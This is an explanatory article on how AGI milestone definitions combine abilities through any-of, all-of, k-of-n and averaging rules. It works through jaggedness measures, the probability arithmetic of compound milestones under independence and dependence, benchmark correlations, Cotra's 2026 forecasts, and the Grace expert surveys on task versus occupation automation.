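# All, any or most: how AGI milestones combine abilities, and what happens when the abilities arrive unevenly

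## Compound milestones and uneven abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Its definitions differ, but many list abilities, tests or occupations and state how much of the list an AI system must cover. A milestone defined this way is a *compound milestone*, which consists of a list of conditions and a rule for combining them. The rule matters because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so the conditions can come true at very different times. Two definitions with the same list but different rules can therefore be met years apart.

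Two tests are enough to show the effect. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared two of Google's models with people in mathematics and visual reasoning. The mathematics test was AIME 2025, an invitational contest for American school students, and the visual reasoning test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, where the comparison group was in effect a group of experts, and 1.02 below the human average on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. On the usual bell curve, about one person in six scores more than one standard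 deviation above the average.

Now suppose the milestone is "an AI model reaches the human average". Both models pass if reaching the average on either test is enough, but only Gemini 3 Pro passes if a model must reach it on both.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Mean of the two | +0.49 | +1.38 |
| Human average on either test | passes | passes |
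| Human average on both tests | fails | passes |
| Mean at or above the human average | passes | passes |

The "either" rule is an *any-of* (or disjunctive) definition, which a system satisfies by meeting at least one listed condition. The "both" rule is an *all-of* (or conjunctive) definition, which requires every listed condition. A *k-of-n* definition requires at least k of the n listed conditions, such as 8 of 10. Any-of is 1-of-n and all-of is n-of-n, so anyone who writes one of these definitions chooses a value of k, even if the text doesn't state it.

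An *average-score definition* requires the mean of a system's scores on several abilities to reach a set level, so a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro passes under this rule with a mean of 0.49, although it solved 41% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% for the average person.

Under an all-of definition, the milestone's date depends only on the *last item*, the listed condition that AI systems meet latest. Here that was visual reasoning, so a perfect mathematics score from Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have brought the milestone forward.

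A *nested condition* is a single item in a list that itself contains an "all", an "any" or a "most". "AI can do AI research" is an example, because the field includes many tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own coding agents, found that their performance was uneven across these tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Whether such agents "can do AI research" depends on how many of the field's tasks the phrase covers, which it doesn't specify.

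Many definitions add a *single-system clause*, which requires the same AI system to meet the conditions. Without it, a milestone that requires both mathematics and puzzle-solving would count as reached if one program could do the mathematics and another could solve the puzzles, even if no system could do both.

### Forecasting questions and how they resolve

A forecasting question describes a future event in enough detail that people can put a probability or a date on it now and a referee can later decide whether it happened, and when. This official decision is called *resolution*. A well-written question states a deadline, the evidence that will count, and who decides.

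The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published a modest example on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She listed tasks she thought AI probably would, or probably would not, be able to do by 11:59 pm Pacific time on December 31 of that year. An AI system could spend about as much on computation as a person would charge for the same job. If nobody could test a task directly, she would rely on the judgement of friends who follow AI closely. Most forecasting platforms are more formal, but their questions have the same parts and share a weakness. People resolve questions from the evidence they can find, so a question may resolve months after AI gains the ability if no one demonstrates it sooner.

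Compound milestones make the referee's job harder because a question with ten conditions requires ten facts, rather than the one needed for a yes-or-no question about a single test. If the question has a single-system clause, all ten facts must be about the same system. A missing result on one obscure test can delay the resolution of an all-of question that everyone regards as settled in substance.

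### Measuring unevenness

A *capability profile* is a system's level on each of a set of abilities, measured against people. *Jaggedness* is how far that profile departs from the human pattern, with peaks in some abilities and gaps in others. The word comes from the working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which studied AI's effect on knowledge workers. *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

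People's abilities are uneven too. Nearly everyone finds it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two six-digit numbers. Morris and colleagues therefore count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and as jagged only where they differ from it. Their method has several steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

The first step is to decide which abilities to include. The paper discusses three sources: the ten to twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish, practical skills such as coding or writing, and the tasks for which people actually use AI. Lists of practical skills can be very long. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A profile with too few categories can hide a peak or a gap, while one with too many is hard to read.

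The next step is to choose a comparison group, either ordinary adults or experts. The model's standardised score on each test is the number of standard deviations its raw score falls above or below that group's average. On AIME 2025, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its standardised score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On the puzzles, the same calculation gives (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02.

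The method then clips the scores at a limit, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. This prevents a single score from outweighing all the others when computers are far better than people at a task. The paper acknowledges that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggests tying it to a human level, such as the 99th percentile (about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1).

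The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks, zᵢ the clipped score on task i, and z̄ the mean of the clipped scores. With only two tasks this is half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 1.50 and Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.91. The newer model is smoother by this measure, because it gained much more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

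J measures only the spread of a model's scores, so it is of limited use for judging whether a milestone has arrived. Checking an all-of definition requires the model's score for each ability. A model that scored 3.0 in mathematics and 0 on the puzzles would have the same index as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would pass the "both" rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails. A model two standard deviations below people at everything would have an index of 0. A model more than three standard deviations above people at everything would also have an index of 0, even if its scores varied widely, because clipping would turn every score into a 3.

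The comparison group matters as much. In the worked example, one baseline came from strong contest mathematicians and the other from a broader group of people. If ordinary adults had set both baselines, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its index would have been about 2. Morris and colleagues use the two-task calculation only to illustrate their method. They do not endorse the two benchmarks and leave measuring real models to later work, so 1.50 and 0.91 are not estimates of how jagged the two Gemini models are overall.

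### The floor, the peaks and whether the gaps will close

For compound milestones, the paper's more useful idea is its distinction between a floor and the peaks above it. The floor is the level of ability a system reaches across the whole set of skills, and peaks are the abilities well above that level. Morris and colleagues measure progress towards AGI by the floor, but they argue that peaks in particular sectors could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. A forecaster who watched only the floor could miss those peaks. But they add that without some minimum of memory or planning, even a very high peak in mathematics would probably have little effect.

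An all-of definition is met when the weakest listed ability is good enough, and an any-of definition when the strongest is. Both definitions still make sense when abilities are uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, argues that even under the strictest definition, expert-level performance on all tasks, unevenness just means that AI has not yet passed people everywhere. According to the review, the main difficulty is that researchers do not agree on how to combine results from different domains into one verdict. It recommends tracking several abilities separately instead of using a single threshold.

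It is unclear how long uneven abilities will matter. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they also set out the opposite view, that it is a passing phase because a sufficiently advanced system would learn whatever it lacked. If that view is right, systems will meet any-of definitions but not all-of definitions for a while, then meet the remaining conditions at about the same time.

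Individual gaps certainly do close, and quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the puzzles in the Gemini example. When it came out in 2025, leading systems scored under 5% on it, while 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts. In the contest built around the test, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The website of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with trick questions, used to state that people without special training outperformed every model. Its makers have since struck the statement out. (Their human baseline, 83.7%, came from nine people.)

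This is weaker evidence for the passing-phase view than it looks. The 91.25% is a contest entry's score. If a milestone requires a single system to have every ability on a list, and the list also includes, say, conversation or law, the score counts only if the same entry can do those too. Closing the gap on one test also doesn't close it on the others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports, citing the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Housework is therefore a strong candidate for the last ability to arrive on any list that includes it.

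### How uneven leading models were in late 2026

The most careful recent test of the floor is deliberately easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models could not search the web or run code.

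Kelly and colleagues scored the answers in several ways. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success among repeated attempts was enough. The strictest score credited a family only if a model answered all four of its prompts correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in all. On that score the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The models and the easy questions were the same, so the gap between 100% and 85.8% comes from applying an all-of rule instead of an any-of rule to repeated attempts. Across all 18 models, this gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

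The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got every answer right in about 70% of the families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects made up 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Some of the concentration in visual errors reflects the exam itself, since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image.

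Two features of the design call for caution in comparing the models with people. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam consists of known weak spots rather than a sample of everyday tasks. Faisal notes that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' 96% to 98%. No comparable human figure exists for 16 correct answers in a row. The exam shows that leading models are not fully reliable at easy tasks, but it does not establish that they are less reliable than people.

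It does show that a model's overall rank is a poor guide to its weakest abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 swept only 73.7% of the families, yet it and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

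Cotra's forecasts cover more varied tasks. In each of five domains, she had paired a task she thought AI was about 80% likely to be able to do by the end of 2026 with a harder one she put at about 20%. She scored all ten as of August 13 in "Hurtling through 2026", a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Domain | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not met |
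| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel of similar quality | Not met |
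| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | "Beaten in spirit" |

By mid-August, AI had arguably done the hardest task in mathematics, while the party task was in doubt and AI still couldn't make the four-minute film. The milestone "any of the five harder tasks" was therefore arguably met before "all of the five easier tasks". If progress had been even, AI would have finished the easier list before it managed anything on the harder one. A milestone of "three of the five easier tasks" would have depended on whether the visual novel counted.

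These verdicts are those of one forecaster, Cotra, who had considerable help from two AI models. She points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Some entries are also doubtful for reasons that have little to do with ability. For the birthday party, one model's answer was that an AI had probably done it already without anyone documenting it, and the other's was that no AI had. Cotra leaned towards no, and remarked that every component of the task seemed to be in place but nobody could point to an example.

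Cotra's January prediction about mathematics required a publishable paper, which takes both a result and an exposition of it. During the summer, AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers verified them. Cotra was ready to call the prediction beaten until several people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. By August, AI had clearly met only the first of the two requirements.

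## The arithmetic of all, any and most

Suppose a milestone lists five abilities, A to E, and the first AI system with ability A appears in 2024, B and C follow in 2025, D in 2027 and E in 2034.

| Rule | Ability that completes it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | A | 2024 |
| Three of five | B or C, whichever comes later | 2025 |
| Four of five | D | 2027 |
| All five | E | 2034 |

In general, a k-of-n milestone arrives on the k-th earliest of its n dates, so an any-of milestone arrives on the earliest and an all-of milestone on the latest. Statisticians call the k-th smallest number in a set its k-th *order statistic*. Engineers use the same rule for a machine that stops working once k of its parts have failed. Its lifetime is the k-th order statistic of the parts' lifetimes, as *Equivalence of the Hazard Rate and Usual Stochastic Orders for Parallel Systems* (2019) explains.

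Each rule ignores most of the list. If E arrived in 2050 instead of 2034, the all-of date would move by sixteen years and the other three dates wouldn't move at all. If A had arrived in 2010, only the any-of date would change. Deleting E altogether would bring the all-of date forward to 2027. (Definitions that average scores follow a different arithmetic, in which every item has some influence.)

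The average of the five dates is 2027. If all five abilities had arrived together in that year, every rule would have given that date. The ten-year gap between the any-of date and the all-of date is entirely due to the abilities arriving at different times.

The rule assumes that AI doesn't lose an ability once it has gained it, and it dates the milestone itself, not its resolution.

### From dates to probabilities

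Before the abilities arrive, a forecaster can only estimate their probabilities. Suppose that by some future year A has a 0.95 chance of having arrived, B and C 0.9 each, D 0.8 and E 0.3. The milestone's probability depends on these five numbers and also on whether the arrival of one ability makes the others more likely.

The simplest assumption is that the abilities are independent, so that learning whether one has arrived gives no information about the rest. The chance of all five is then the product of the separate chances:

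0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.18

For the any-of milestone it is easier to calculate the chance that it fails, which requires all five abilities to be missing:

1 − (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.00007 = 0.99993

"At least four of five" takes more work. The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) gives a compact formula for k-of-n systems, but it applies only when every part has the same chance of working. With unequal chances, the forecaster has to add up the separate ways of succeeding. Either all five abilities are present, or exactly one is missing:

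| What has arrived | Chance |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.185 |
| All but A | 0.010 |
| All but B | 0.021 |
| All but C | 0.021 |
| All but D | 0.046 |
| All but E | 0.431 |
| Total | 0.71 |

Most of the total comes from futures in which only E is missing, so the four-of-five milestone has arrived but the all-of milestone has not.

Independence is a strong assumption. *Reliability* shows the danger of relying on it with the example of a spacecraft that carries three identical computers and accepts any answer that two of them agree on. If each computer has a 0.9 chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least two work is 0.972. But if all three run the same faulty program, the extra computers don't make the system more reliable.

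AI abilities may likewise share causes, such as more computing power or better training methods. In the extreme case, one common cause drives all of them and they arrive in a fixed order, with A first, then B and C, then D, then E. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, ranked from the fastest AI progress to the slowest. E has arrived in the fastest 30, D in the fastest 80, B and C in the fastest 90, and A in the fastest 95. In any future where E has arrived, so have the other four, so the chance of all five is E's chance, 0.30. The chance of at least four is D's, 0.80, and the chance of at least one is A's, 0.95.

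Compared with independence, the common cause raises the chance of reaching the all-of milestone from 0.18 to 0.30 and lowers the chance of reaching the any-of milestone from almost 1 to 0.95. When abilities rise and fall together, they are more likely to all succeed and also more likely to all fail.

Some limits hold however the abilities are related. An all-of milestone can never be more likely than its least likely item, because that item is present whenever the milestone is met. An any-of milestone can never be less likely than its most likely item. With p₁ to pₙ as the chances of the n items, the full bounds are:

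max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(any) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

For the invented list, the chance of all five abilities must lie between 0 and 0.30, and the chance of at least one between 0.95 and 1. The fixed order gives the highest possible chance of all five, 0.30, and the lowest possible chance of at least one, 0.95. A chance of all five near 0 would require progress on some abilities to hold back others, for example if companies could improve E only by neglecting the rest.

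Dependence between abilities also affects forecasts of dates. If five independent abilities each have an even chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all five have arrived by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the chance that at least one has is about 97%. So the median date is well after 2030 for the all-of milestone and well before it for the any-of milestone, even though each ability has a median of 2030. The latest of the individual medians is the correct median for the whole list if the abilities arrive in a fixed order, but it is too early if they are independent.

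### Unevenness matters most when abilities rise together

The five chances in the example average 0.77. Comparing them with an even list, on which every ability has a chance of 0.77, isolates the effect of unevenness.

| Rule | Uneven list, independent | Uneven list, fixed order | Even list, independent | Even list, fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | above 0.999 | 0.95 | above 0.999 | 0.77 |
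| At least three | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| At least four | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All five | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Unevenness lowers the chance of all five abilities arriving from 0.27 to 0.18 if they are independent, and from 0.77 to 0.30 if they are fully dependent. The drop is smaller for independent abilities because an all-of milestone then has five separate ways to fail, so it is unlikely even when no ability lags. When all five always arrive together, the milestone is as likely as any one of them, so if one ability starts to lag, it accounts for almost all of the added chance of failure.

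The four-of-five rule, by contrast, is slightly more likely to be met on the uneven list than on the even one, because it can be met without E and the other four abilities all have above-average chances. Allowing one exception therefore protects against one bad gap but would help much less with two.

Real abilities presumably fall between independence and a fixed order. A standard way to model this is to give each ability a hidden score that follows a bell curve, with the same correlation between every pair of scores. An ability counts as arrived if its score exceeds a threshold, which the modeller sets to give that ability its assigned chance of arriving. With a correlation of 0.4, the chance of all five on the uneven list is about 0.26. With 0.7 it is about 0.29, close to the ceiling of 0.30, because E arrives mostly in futures where progress is fast, and in those the easier abilities have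 nearly always arrived too. On the even list, a correlation of 0.7 gives about 0.55, still far below the ceiling of 0.77.

When one item on a list clearly lags behind the rest, the exact strength of the dependence between items hardly matters as long as it is fairly strong. A forecaster would do better to spend the time on the lagging item. The strength of the dependence can matter more than anything else if the items are equally difficult.

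### How strongly AI abilities rise together

Most of the available evidence comes from benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which measure how similarly two tests rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, cites work by Ilić and Gignac that found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests.

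These figures are probably less useful to a forecaster than they look. Later models tend to be better at everything, so scores on two tests that both cover many years of models will correlate even if companies improved the two abilities through unrelated work. Epoch AI makes this point about its own data, which for one benchmark runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A correlation across models of such different ages doesn't show how much earlier a forecaster should expect, say, film-making if mathematics arrives two years ahead of expectations.

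Comparing models of similar age removes some of the problem. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this with four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. He looked for a common factor, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the variation. The figure fell to 80% among seven models from the following six months, and to 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in a set of cognitive tests.

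This may mean that AI abilities became less correlated as companies began to specialise their models, but the last figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor. With so few models, a common factor accounts for at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common, so 64% is hard to interpret either way.

A larger set of benchmarks shows a similar but less extreme pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first factor accounts for about half of the variation. A weaker second factor, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at working through computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of the time had the five highest scores on it. *A Rosetta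 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes each model by a single capability number and finds that number a good predictor overall, but acknowledges that this kind of specialisation can reverse the ranking of two models from one domain to another.

Why one factor explains so much is an open question. The Claudiness post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The post treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

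Both worlds produce some dependence between arrival dates, because even in the contingent world a fall in investment would slow every ability at once. But only in the deep world should we expect general progress to eventually produce the last ability on a list. In the contingent world, an ability that few customers pay for could lag for a long time, and the order of arrival would depend on what companies chose to fund.

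Dependence is also weaker outside the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks related to acting in the physical world and attributed only about half of their agreement to general capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that ability tests had weak or even negative correlations with safety tests, which cover areas such as bias and privacy. If a milestone requires an AI system to be both highly capable and unbiased, a system that meets the first condition therefore won't necessarily meet the second.

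The evidence suggests strong but incomplete dependence among the abilities that companies train for and test most. This puts the chance of meeting an uneven all-of list much closer to the fixed-order figure than to the independent one. The gaps between abilities could still be large, because correlation measures whether abilities move together, not how far apart they are. In the fixed-order version of the example, where the abilities are as dependent as they can be, E's chance is only 0.30 when A's is 0.95.

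### Longer lists and hidden "alls"

Adding an item to an all-of list can only delay the milestone or leave its date unchanged. If a sixth ability, F, arrived in 2030, the invented milestone would still arrive in 2034, with E. If F arrived in 2040, the milestone would move to 2040. Adding an item to an any-of list can only bring the milestone forward or leave its date unchanged, because the first ability to arrive sets the date.

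When abilities are added to a k-of-n definition, the effect on the milestone's date depends on whether k also rises, and by how much. Changing "four of five" to "four of six" can only bring the date forward, because the new item is an extra way to reach four. Changing it to "five of six" can only delay the date, because the list grows but still allows only one exception. Keeping the proportion fixed, as in a change from four of five to eight of ten, can shift the date in either direction.

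When a milestone requires every ability on a long list, small doubts about each one can make the whole unlikely. The American database of work activities that Morris and colleagues mention has 232 entries. If AI had a 99% chance of mastering each by some year, and the activities were independent, the chance of mastering all of them would be about 10%. If they were fully dependent, so that AI mastered either all or none, it would be 99%. Forecasting each activity more carefully would not narrow that range, because it comes from not knowing how the activities are related.

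A list often contains more requirements than items, because one item can cover several tasks. Suppose ability C is "can do AI research" and covers four tasks, which AI masters in 2024, 2025, 2028 and 2031. C arrives in 2024 if any one task is enough, in 2028 if three are needed, and in 2031 if all four are. If C requires all four, the three-of-five milestone moves from 2025 to 2027 and the four-of-five milestone from 2027 to 2031. The all-of date stays at 2034, but only because E arrives later than C.

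Calculating a nested condition means working from the inside outwards. *Reliability* does this for a stereo with a CD player that has a 0.97 chance of working, an amplifier (0.99) and two speakers (0.98 each). If the stereo needs all four parts, its chance of working is 0.922. If it needs only one of the speakers, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.9996, and the stereo's chance of working is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.9996, or 0.960. A definition is therefore easier to meet when an item in an "all" list is itself an "any", whereas a nested "all" only makes the list longer.

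A single-system clause is another hidden "all". Each date in the invented list is when the first system with that ability appeared, and the five dates may belong to five different systems. If the first system with E, in 2034, is a specialised model that lacks B, and no system has all five abilities until 2036, an all-of milestone arrives in 2034 without the clause and in 2036 with it. The clause can never make a milestone arrive earlier. It doesn't affect a simple any-of definition, because a single system with one listed ability already meets that definition.

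The delay is longest when different systems lead on different abilities. The Claudiness factor is one sign that they do, and *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* offers another. Raw scores on two of its tests, one of spatial reasoning from video and one of perception across several images, are almost uncorrelated (0.002). Among models of equal general capability, the correlation is −0.36, so a model that is strong on one tends to be weak on the other. A forecaster who looked up the best score on each test would conclude that AI had both skills, perhaps well before any one model did.

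Conditions that apply to the whole list have a similar effect. If a system must do everything for no more than a human would cost, or succeed on every attempt, each of the five items becomes harder, and E may no longer come last.

### How people misjudge compound events

People are bad at doing this arithmetic by intuition, and they err in a predictable direction. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles, some of which depended on a single event and others on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of these gambles, which all involve drawing marbles from a bag and replacing each one before the next draw.

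| Type | To win, a player must | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 |
| All-of | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 |
| Any-of | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |

The all-of gamble has a 0.9⁷ chance of winning. The any-of gamble loses only if all seven marbles are white, which also has a chance of 0.9⁷, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.9⁷. Most people preferred the all-of gamble to the simple one and the simple one to the any-of gamble, choosing the less likely event both times.

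Tversky and Kahneman explain this by *anchoring*, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. People start from 90% in the all-of gamble and don't come down far enough, and they start from 10% in the any-of gamble and don't go up far enough. The same habit appears in multiplication. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 40,320, gave a median answer of 2,250. The median was only 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, and so started from smaller products.

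The marble gambles show the direction of the error but give little indication of its size, because the true chances differ by only two percentage points. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny measured the size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013). They had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching repeated draws, then estimate the chance of getting two particular marbles from two different boxes. The estimates were too high by 0.18 on average. After a second round of draws, the students ranked the pairs by likelihood more accurately, but their estimates were still too high by 0.17. About half the time, a student rated a pair as more likely than one of its two draws alone.

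Nilsson and colleagues found that most participants seemed to average the two chances, with extra weight on the lower, instead of multiplying them. For chances of 0.5 and 0.8, multiplication gives 0.40, while an average with four-fifths of the weight on the lower chance gives 0.56. An average can't fall below the lower chance, so averaging almost always gives an overestimate. In a second experiment, memory aids that kept the separate chances in view reduced the error.

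Tversky and Kahneman argue that people are too optimistic about finishing a plan on time, such as developing a new product, because a plan is usually an all-of event in which every step has to succeed. They also argue that people underestimate the risk of a breakdown in a complex system such as a nuclear reactor, because this is an any-of event in which one failed part can be enough. If AI forecasters make the same mistake, they will expect all-of milestones too early and any-of milestones too late.

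The marble draws in these experiments were independent, so multiplying was correct. If AI abilities rise together, however, an estimate above the product may be right. A forecaster who gives the invented all-of milestone a chance of 0.28, well above the independent figure of 0.18, may have made no mistake. An estimate of 0.5 is wrong under any assumption, because the milestone requires E, which has a chance of only 0.3. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this limit perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability, and a forecaster can check it without knowing how the abilities are related.

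## Expert surveys that ask about every task or every occupation

The best-known forecasts of advanced AI concern an all-of milestone. Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. She and her colleagues ask when machines will be better than people at everything, but they don't provide a list, so each respondent has to decide what "everything" includes.

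The question comes in two versions. *High-level machine intelligence* is reached when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, respondents should ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should judge what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Neither version requires a single system to do everything, so different machines could handle surgery and sales.

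No respondent answers about both tasks and occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the 2023 survey were randomly assigned one version, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed horizons, such as 10 or 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the years at which the average reached 10% and 50%.

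| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The latest of these forecasts date from October 2023, before the first models trained to reason at length. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in July 2025 Grace wrote that its results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The journal article on the earlier surveys, which came out in October 2025, does not include the 2024 results.

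### Why the two dates should be close

An occupation is made up of tasks, including deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there is no part of any occupation that people still do better. The date when machines can do every occupation therefore can't be later than the date when they can do every task, although it could be earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. But in all three surveys, the forecast date for every occupation is later, by 77, 104 and 69 years.

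Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the task version tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed horizons in 2023, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance that they could do every occupation within 50, according to the reanalysis in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Disruption could account for that difference only if a typical respondent thought a major disruption at least 80% likely.

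Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or that they may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The explanation about physical work fits the other answers poorly. Respondents expected AI to be able to fold laundry within ten years and wire a new house within 17, both well before "every task". When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. No manual trade was in the top five. The explanation about adoption is harder to check.

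The order of the questions probably matters more. People who got the occupation version first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last and gave a date for it, before giving a date for all occupations. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that asking about specific jobs first "massively changes" the forecasts. These questions prompt people to think about which occupation will come last, and the task version has no such prompt.

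The change between 2022 and 2023 supports this explanation. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, the average date for the self-chosen last occupation moved about 32 years earlier, excluding the most extreme answers. The date for all occupations moved about 38 years earlier, and the date for every task moved only about 12. So the forecast for all occupations seems to have followed the forecast for the last one, though the margins of error on the two larger shifts are more than 20 years either way.

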